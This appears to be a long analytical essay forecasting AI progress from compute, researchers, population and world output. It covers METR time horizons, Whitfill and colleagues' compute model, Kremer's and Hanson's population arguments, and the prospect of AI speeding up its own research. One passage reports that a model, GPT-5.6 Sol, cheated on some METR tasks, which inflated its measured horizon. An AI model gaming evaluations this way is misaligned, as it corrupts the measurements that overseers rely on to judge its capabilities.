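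The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons depends on where the trend starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

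A forecaster who picks the wrong starting year can be out of date within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model in January managed about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year, so her forecast already allowed for some acceleration. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart.

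Time horizons then became harder to measure. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR endorsed none of these figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in November and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. AI did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

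The time horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it, because the horizon kept rising quickly afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, up from 60, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

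### Why the horizon might follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues begin with two observations about the years up to 2025: the horizon grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did the compute that OpenAI used for research. They then assume that the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier and F can be any smooth function. If *g* stands for the growth rate of a quantity, meaning the yearly change in its natural logarithm, it follows that

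g_Y = ε (g_A + g_C).

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Their next assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments, and that the only thing limiting experiments is compute. They use a version of the Jones equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This ratio settles at a constant only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

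g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

They estimate that algorithmic progress moves most of the way to this rate within months, because compute grows so quickly.

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, R. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

**g_Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g_R.**

Since the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

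Much of the predicted slowdown comes from the second assumption. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5-fold a year whatever happened to compute, halving the growth of compute from its present fivefold rate would slow the horizon's growth by only 28%. In their model it slows by 50%, because less compute also means fewer experiments and therefore slower algorithmic progress.

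### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant and the algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. The Llama models' horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, though in a less careful run than usual, and the researchers inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

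The fit used one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their compute. Replacing actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training result raised R² to 0.949.

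The slope was about 0.45, so with fixed algorithms, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

This is decent support for a straight line, but it comes from just two families of fairly weak models, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It also tests only the link from training compute to the horizon, and does not show that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which is the assumption that makes the delays long. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

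### How long the delays are

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This slowdown moves the projected date for one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is seven years later than the trend implies.

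A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they need comes after it begins. Suppose compute growth fell to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. The remaining progress would take three times as long, so a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive in 2031, one due in 2030 would arrive in 2034, and one due in 2032 would arrive in 2040. An AI's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it is further from any given target length when growth slows, and the slowdown delays it more.

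The delays grow further if additional compute improves models less as they get larger. A curve that allows for this fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, models can complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The table applies the proportional rule to more recent measurements. It starts from METR's May 2026 estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000. Halving the growth rate of compute means that compute grows 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five) instead of fivefold. The halved columns assume that the slowdown happens immediately.

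| Doubling time on the old trend | One month, compute unchanged | One month, growth halved | One year, compute unchanged | One year, growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | March 2028 | December 2029 | February 2030 | October 2033 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | July 2027 | October 2028 | November 2028 | May 2031 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | March 2027 | December 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |

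In the middle row, reaching one-month tasks takes 3.4 doublings, which is 443 days at 131 days each, or 887 days if each doubling takes twice as long. Using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 delays the date for one-month tasks by 12 months, compared with 15 months for halving compute growth in the middle row. Disagreement about the past trend therefore matters almost as much here as disagreement about future compute. Even the slowest trend now reaches one-month tasks about a year before 2029, the date Whitfill and colleagues got by simple extrapolation.

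These dates are for tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and, at 80% reliability, grow far more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports this. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

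Simple curves through those points put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Both are far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and both 80% figures lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. Still, they suggest that the 80% milestones could arrive later than forecast for reasons unrelated to compute.

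### Adding researchers to the model

Leaving out researchers looks like a serious omission, and Whitfill and colleagues test it in an appendix. They replace experimental compute with a mixture of compute and labour, E^(1−α)L^α, which changes the result to

g_Y = ε [(1 + (λ/β)(1−α)) g_R + (λ/β) α g_L].

For OpenAI they use α = 0.67, so labour counts for twice as much as compute in finding new algorithms, and λ/β = 0.95. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With research compute growing fivefold, the two terms in the brackets are

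1.31 × 1.61 = 2.11 for compute and 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.30 for labour.

Compute therefore accounts for 88% of the growth. Halving its growth rate slows the horizon's growth by 44%, close to the paper's estimate of about 45%. Labour has a large weight but barely changes the result, because the number of researchers grows so slowly. If OpenAI also hired more slowly, which seems likely since the same investors fund both compute and hiring, the slowdown would be close to the original 50%.

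So the first weak assumption matters little while all the researchers are people. The formula also assumes that labour can smoothly replace compute, and how far it can is a harder question.

### When AI does the research

The second assumption, that AI does not speed up its own research, is much more doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more hardware. They say the model holds only until one begins.

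AI could offset a compute slowdown by adding to research labour. If the growth rate of compute halved, their labour equation implies that effective research labour, including AI's work, would have to grow 8.4-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. If it grew fivefold a year, the horizon would grow 14% more slowly than before.

Staff at Anthropic have reported productivity gains of about the required size. On average they estimated a 12-fold gain, double their estimate from a few months before, according to The Indian Express. Doubling every four months would be an eightfold increase per year. Even if the surveys are right, a researcher who finishes the coding 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments.

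A small trial gives a more reliable but narrower estimate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial had only one task, with a result that is easy to measure, so the gain on research as a whole could be much smaller.

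OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If compute were the only thing limiting research, no team would give up any of it for help with coding.

The strongest evidence against strict proportionality comes from METR's autumn investigation, which found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Under the proportional rule, research compute would have had to start growing twice as fast. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

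Two points help defend the model, but neither seems enough to explain a doubling. The model uses total research compute, not just training compute, so a surge in experiments could account for some of the change. METR also measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI, not with time horizons. The 2033 date is better read as a forecast that assumes AI adds little to research, which may already be untrue, at least at Anthropic.

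Anthropic's public position is more guarded. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Whether compute growth will slow

Compute growth is unlikely to slow much within a year. Mowshowitz quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months in training compute, compute for experiments, data or algorithms. METR was not confident in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The conclusion fits OpenAI's projection, in which compute growth starts to slow around 2028.

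Money is the clearest limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's growth rates for chip sales and for performance per dollar imply that spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.49). If all AI capital spending grew that fast from its current level of nearly $1 trillion a year, it would reach $10 trillion in four and a half years, which is nearly a tenth of current world output. Investors might spend that much if AI were already transforming the economy, but they seem unlikely to otherwise.

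Leading developers also cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once their share stops growing, training compute will probably grow no faster than the chip supply. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 57% of the fivefold rate on a logarithmic scale, so under the proportional rule, a horizon that doubled every 131 days would instead double every 230 days. That is close to the halved case in the table, and it could happen without a fall in investment. If spending stopped growing and only cheaper chips added compute, the doubling time would be about 17 months.

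Delays in power supply and construction could bring the slowdown forward, since even a developer with enough money has to wait for data centres. Companies could also choose to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this year for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

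If the largest training runs grew more slowly, AI progress would not necessarily slow as much as these doubling times suggest. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes most of that year's gains to better techniques rather than larger runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from about 5% to 25% in ten months. But developers needed compute to run the experiments that led to those techniques.

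### An early peak and a long tail

A likely slowdown also changes how a forecast distributes probability across years. If a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute, as Erdil did, the chance of reaching the milestone in a given year is proportional to how many orders of magnitude compute grows that year. Years of fast growth therefore get much more probability than the slower years that follow.

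Suppose the milestone needs anywhere from the same amount of training compute as today to ten billion times as much, a range of ten orders of magnitude. Compute grows fivefold a year from 2027 to 2030, covering 0.7 of an order of magnitude each year. Growth then either continues at that rate or slows to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what cheaper chips alone would provide.

| | Fivefold growth throughout | Growth slows to 1.5-fold in 2031 |
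|---|---|---|
| Chance in each year, 2027–2030 | 7% | 7% |
| Chance in each later year | 7% | 1.8% |
| 50% chance by | early 2034 | mid-2043 |
| 90% chance by | late 2039 | early 2066 |

The slowdown delays the median by nine years and the 90% date by 26, but leaves the chance of success by 2030 at 28%. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect compute growth to slow soon for lack of money and still consider the next four years the most likely period for the milestone. Eli Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder has a similar shape, though he had other reasons for the long tail.

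The early peak depends on giving reasonable probability to low compute requirements. In this example, someone who is sure that the milestone needs at least 10,000 times today's compute would give no probability to the years before 2031, and the slowdown would delay their whole forecast. AI research done by AI could also make the milestone more likely in the later years, by raising effective compute after hardware growth has slowed.

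If neither applies and 2030 ends without success, the forecaster should become more pessimistic about the years just ahead. The remaining probability is 72%, of which 1.8 points fall in 2031, so the chance of success that year is 2.4%, about a third of the chance they had given 2027.

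## Researchers and population as the driver

People discovered the algorithms that make compute useful, so a forecaster can also use the number of people as an input metric. Discovering an idea takes the same effort no matter how many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

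"People" can mean the whole population, all researchers or only AI researchers, and these groups grow at very different rates. The table shows how wide the forecast would be for each group if the forecaster knew the requirement only to within a factor of 1,000.

| What the forecaster counts | Annual growth | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.9% | 771 years |
| Researchers in the United States, 1930–2014 | 4.3% | 164 years |
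| AI researchers, Davidson's preferred estimate | 11% | 66 years |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | two- to threefold | 6 to 10 years |

### How many AI researchers there are

The most relevant of these counts is also the hardest to make, so Davidson had to rely on indirect measures, such as papers and conference attendance, which gave growth rates from 3% to 21% a year. The 11% he preferred comes from the AI Index 2019, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. However, the number of papers can grow at a different rate from the number of researchers. If each researcher published 3% more papers every year, 11.4% growth in papers would mean only 8% growth in researchers.

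*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of staff growth at leading AI developers from 2022 to 2025, both of which are two- to threefold a year. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that the number of staff at some AI companies at least doubles every year, while the capital those companies receive triples.

OpenAI's growth over a longer period is slower. It had 52 staff in 2016, according to Epoch AI, and roughly 4,500 when it made the plans described in Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Its staff therefore grew about 1.6-fold a year over a decade. The company planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 by hiring about 12 people a day, which would nearly double its staff in a year.

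All these figures count employees, many of whom do no research. OpenAI's planned recruits include salespeople, and Epoch AI found that growth in the leading companies' job openings was concentrated in technical roles that help customers use AI. Comparisons between companies are rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built from company statements and press reports, counts OpenAI's support staff but may miss their counterparts at Google, because it includes only Google's main AI division. Companies also outsource different amounts of work.

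Company headcount is an even poorer guide to the size of the whole field, because when an AI researcher leaves a university for Anthropic, Anthropic's headcount rises but the number of AI researchers in the world stays the same.

None of these growth rates can last long. A field of 100,000 people growing 11% a year would reach eight billion people after 108 years. A company of 5,000 that doubled every year would employ five million within a decade. Davidson allowed for this by assuming that growth in the number of AI researchers falls to about 4% a year after 2036.

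### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Records of world population go back much further than any count of researchers. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used these records to calculate that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate against nature. A larger population might therefore grow faster. If its growth rate rises with a power of its size, the population *N* follows the curve

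N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

which becomes infinite at the date t₀. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit gave k = 0.99, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and t₀ = 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

Because k is close to 1, the population on this curve doubles each time half the remaining time passes. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling takes about 34 years, then 17, then eight. Infinitely many doublings occur before the end of 2026.

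The table compares the curve with the actual population. The figures for 1960 and 1990 come from the data Kremer used, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion |

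For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the forecast curve implied that annual growth would keep rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

*End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the curve with newer data, suggests that the model failed because it ignored finite resources. The economist Michael Kremer has a better explanation, that people became richer and had fewer children. Growth slowed while incomes were rising, which is hard to explain by a shortage of resources.

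Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The paper was partly an argument for birth control and recommended an average family of just over two children. The forecast's failure is still a useful warning, because the curve had fitted almost two thousand years of data and the relationship behind it broke down within about a decade of publication. Roodman's model of world output relies on the same kind of accelerating growth.

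### Kremer's link between people and technology

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic reason why population might have grown this way. In its model, output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. If technology stays the same, a larger population means less income per person. When income rises above the level at which the population holds steady, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population rather than higher income per person. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

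Kremer then assumes that everyone has an equal chance of inventing something, so technology's growth rate is proportional to the population *p*. Together these assumptions give

growth rate of population = g*p* / (1 − α),

where *g* is research productivity per person and 1 − α is land's share of output. The growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's curve with k equal to 1.

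Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and population size alone explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Estimates of ancient populations are very uncertain, but random errors in them would tend to hide this relationship rather than create it.

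The relationship does not hold today. With 8.3 billion people, it would predict population growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to income, so income gradually rises, and once people are rich enough they have fewer children, which slows population growth.

A rising population and improving technology could both have some other cause, so Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced and more densely populated when contact resumed around 1500.

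| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 probability that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by chance.

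That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. The model also ranks the regions better than it predicts their population densities. When Kremer fitted it to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

Kremer's evidence reasonably supports the claim that more people produced more ideas over thousands of years. It helps little in forecasting when AI will arrive, because the world's population grows by about 9% in a decade at current rates, while the share of people who work on AI can multiply. Kremer writes that over shorter periods, differences in researchers' productivity often matter more than differences in population.

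### Hanson's deadline

Population could matter more if it started to shrink. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson argues that the world produces innovations roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. He expects population to peak in about 30 years because of falling fertility, and the economy to shrink with it. Innovation would then slow until it almost stopped, possibly for centuries. Human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing workers, but only if it arrived before the decline had gone too far.

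To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson assumes that the economy keeps doubling every *D* years until the peak and then halves every *H* years forever. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount in total, even over an infinite future. He asks how many years, *T*, a growing economy of the same initial size would take to produce as much. If output at the peak is 1 a year, the two totals are equal when

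H / ln 2 = D (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2, which gives **T = D log₂(1 + H/D)**.

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. If population halves every 60 years, *T* is 23.9 × log₂(3.51), or 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation after the peak | Total from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
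| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

A "year's worth" means one year of innovation in an economy that keeps growing as it has in the past. Hanson concludes that at most a century's worth remains, and that it will be quite a challenge to reach human-level AI in that time. He thinks his totals are slightly too high because a real economy would slow before it began to shrink.

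The date when population peaks matters more than he allows. Davidson cites a United Nations forecast that population will stop growing by 2100. If it peaked that late, the middle estimate would rise from 73 to about 117 years' worth. One reader of the essay objected that innovation caused population growth more than the other way round, and that with better institutions a much smaller population could innovate more than today's.

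A more direct reply is that AI research has grown far faster than either population or the economy. If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year for 30 years, it will be 23 times larger, while the economy in Hanson's scenario will be only 2.4 times larger. Even if innovation as a whole then began to decline, a growing share of it could go to AI. That share cannot rise forever, and AI also depends on chips and power stations that the rest of the economy produces. But a limit on total innovation need not limit AI research for several decades.

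Hanson's argument therefore has little bearing on whether AGI arrives in the 2030s. It matters more if AGI has not arrived by the end of the century. In an example calculated by Davidson, the number of AI researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The example gives a 40% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of research, and still a 28% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years. With a constant workforce, each 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the one before. If the workforce shrank steadily, as Hanson's argument implies, the total would never pass a certain level.

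### Substitutes and complements

AI research needs both people and compute, so a forecast that counts only one of them assumes something about the other. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives output for any amounts of the inputs. A common version for research effort *F*, with compute *K* and labour *L*, is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

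The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually adds almost nothing unless compute grows too.

Suppose compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight. The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows.

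| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

The value of σ matters little while labour grows slowly, but a great deal if AI multiplies labour a thousandfold. Whitfill and colleagues studied compute slowdowns using a labour equation that corresponds to σ = 1.

### Two estimates from the same data

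Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ by measuring how compute per employee changed with the price of compute relative to wages. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio.

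Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

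The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment became more expensive, since models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. They also spent a growing share on experiments despite the rising price, which is what one would expect if they could not do without them.

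The baseline estimate of σ, 2.58, is less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu write that all their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labour complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The difference between 0.89 and 1 may not matter much in practice, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 limits what extra labour can achieve only at about 325 times the original research effort.

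The estimate for experiments was more consistent, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13, but it has a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year. The number therefore cannot respond to prices, so the two inputs will tend to look like complements even if they are not.

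The one-third figure is doubtful. It comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That nine-to-one ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the actual ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

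Whitfill and Wu call for caution about both results, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. A better test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

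### Counting AI systems as researchers

The value of σ matters so much because AI systems could increase research labour far faster than companies can hire. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. If *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* the efficiency of algorithms, *K* the compute available for running the AI and *c* the compute that one copy needs, total labour is

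L = H + AK/c.

Suppose a company has 3,000 human researchers and enough compute to run 30,000 copies of an AI that can do the same work. If better algorithms cut the compute each copy needs to a third, the company can run 90,000 copies on the same chips. Its research workforce grows from 33,000 to 93,000, and the larger workforce can look for further improvements.

Whether this process keeps accelerating on fixed hardware depends on σ and two other parameters: φ from the Jones equation, which sets whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and λ, which falls below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If compute and labour are substitutes (σ above 1), progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is above 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the sum is 1.1, so the condition is met. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight. With a weight of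 two-thirds, the sum falls to 0.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.9, which is not enough. If compute and labour are complements (σ below 1), φ alone would have to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

Current AI systems cannot fully replace a researcher, so counting each copy as one person would be a mistake. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which produce more AI work from the same compute, from capability gains, which reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. In its model the tasks are complements, so even a vast amount of AI work on some of them cannot make up for a shortage of people on the rest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could slow progress even after AI had taken over all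 the tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues account for the quality of AI labour as well as the number of copies. Older estimates suggest that improving a model by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies. At a gain of 15 points a year, the effective AI workforce would grow 9- to 90-fold a year on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these estimates are out of date and combine separate studies of different tasks and models.

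Even such rapid growth may add little to research if AI labour is a small part of the total. They calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. A tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 ECI points, and past data suggest that finding one takes roughly a tenfold increase in research effort. For progress to keep accelerating, a 15-point gain must therefore raise research effort more than tenfold, or by about 15% a point.

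Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in April 2026. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is 9% a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures individual productivity, which probably rose more than total research output. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

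Research spending is another reason to doubt the staff's estimates. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a better AI's effect on research depends on the share of research spending used to run AI. A gain of 9% a point would require a share between 29% and 58%. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on people and experiments. It may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

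Counting AI as researchers has a large effect on Davidson's forecast. At 11% growth, the 70 years of research up to the end of 2026 count as 179 failed trials, and the next ten years add 26. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

26 / (300 + 179 + 26 − 1) = 5%.

Suppose the effective workforce, including AI, doubles every year from 2027. Total researcher-years would grow about 155-fold by the end of 2036. That growth would count as 120 trials instead of 26, which would raise the chance of AGI to 120/598, or 20%.

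Hiring could not produce that growth, because the workforce would have to grow a thousandfold in ten years. AI could, but the 20% figure depends on the assumption that compute for experiments never becomes a bottleneck. If σ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour on fixed compute only doubles research effort. The calculation is also inconsistent with Davidson's framework, because his isolated observer knows nothing about what AI can do and so cannot judge how many researchers it is equivalent to.

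Counting AI as labour also makes the number of researchers depend on compute, because AI researchers run on chips. Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to researcher-years and 30% to training compute, treating them as separate views of what drives progress. If most of the researchers were AI systems, a shortage of chips would lower both forecasts, and averaging them would give much less protection against being wrong about compute.

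## World economic output as the driver

World population is a poor guide to humanity's capacity to invent now that richer people have fewer children. Gross world product (GWP) has kept growing much faster than population, and it also reflects people's skills, machines and technology. Some forecasters have therefore looked for a pattern in GWP over thousands of years and extended it to predict when growth will next accelerate sharply. These forecasts are relevant to AI timelines only because AI seems the most likely cause of such an acceleration.

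### Growth in jumps

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides economic history into a few long periods, or modes, in which output doubles at a steady rate. Most of his data came from the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output back to a million BC. Hanson fitted a combination of three modes to the data and added an earlier one for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains.

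| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

If the next mode is faster by one of the same three factors, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

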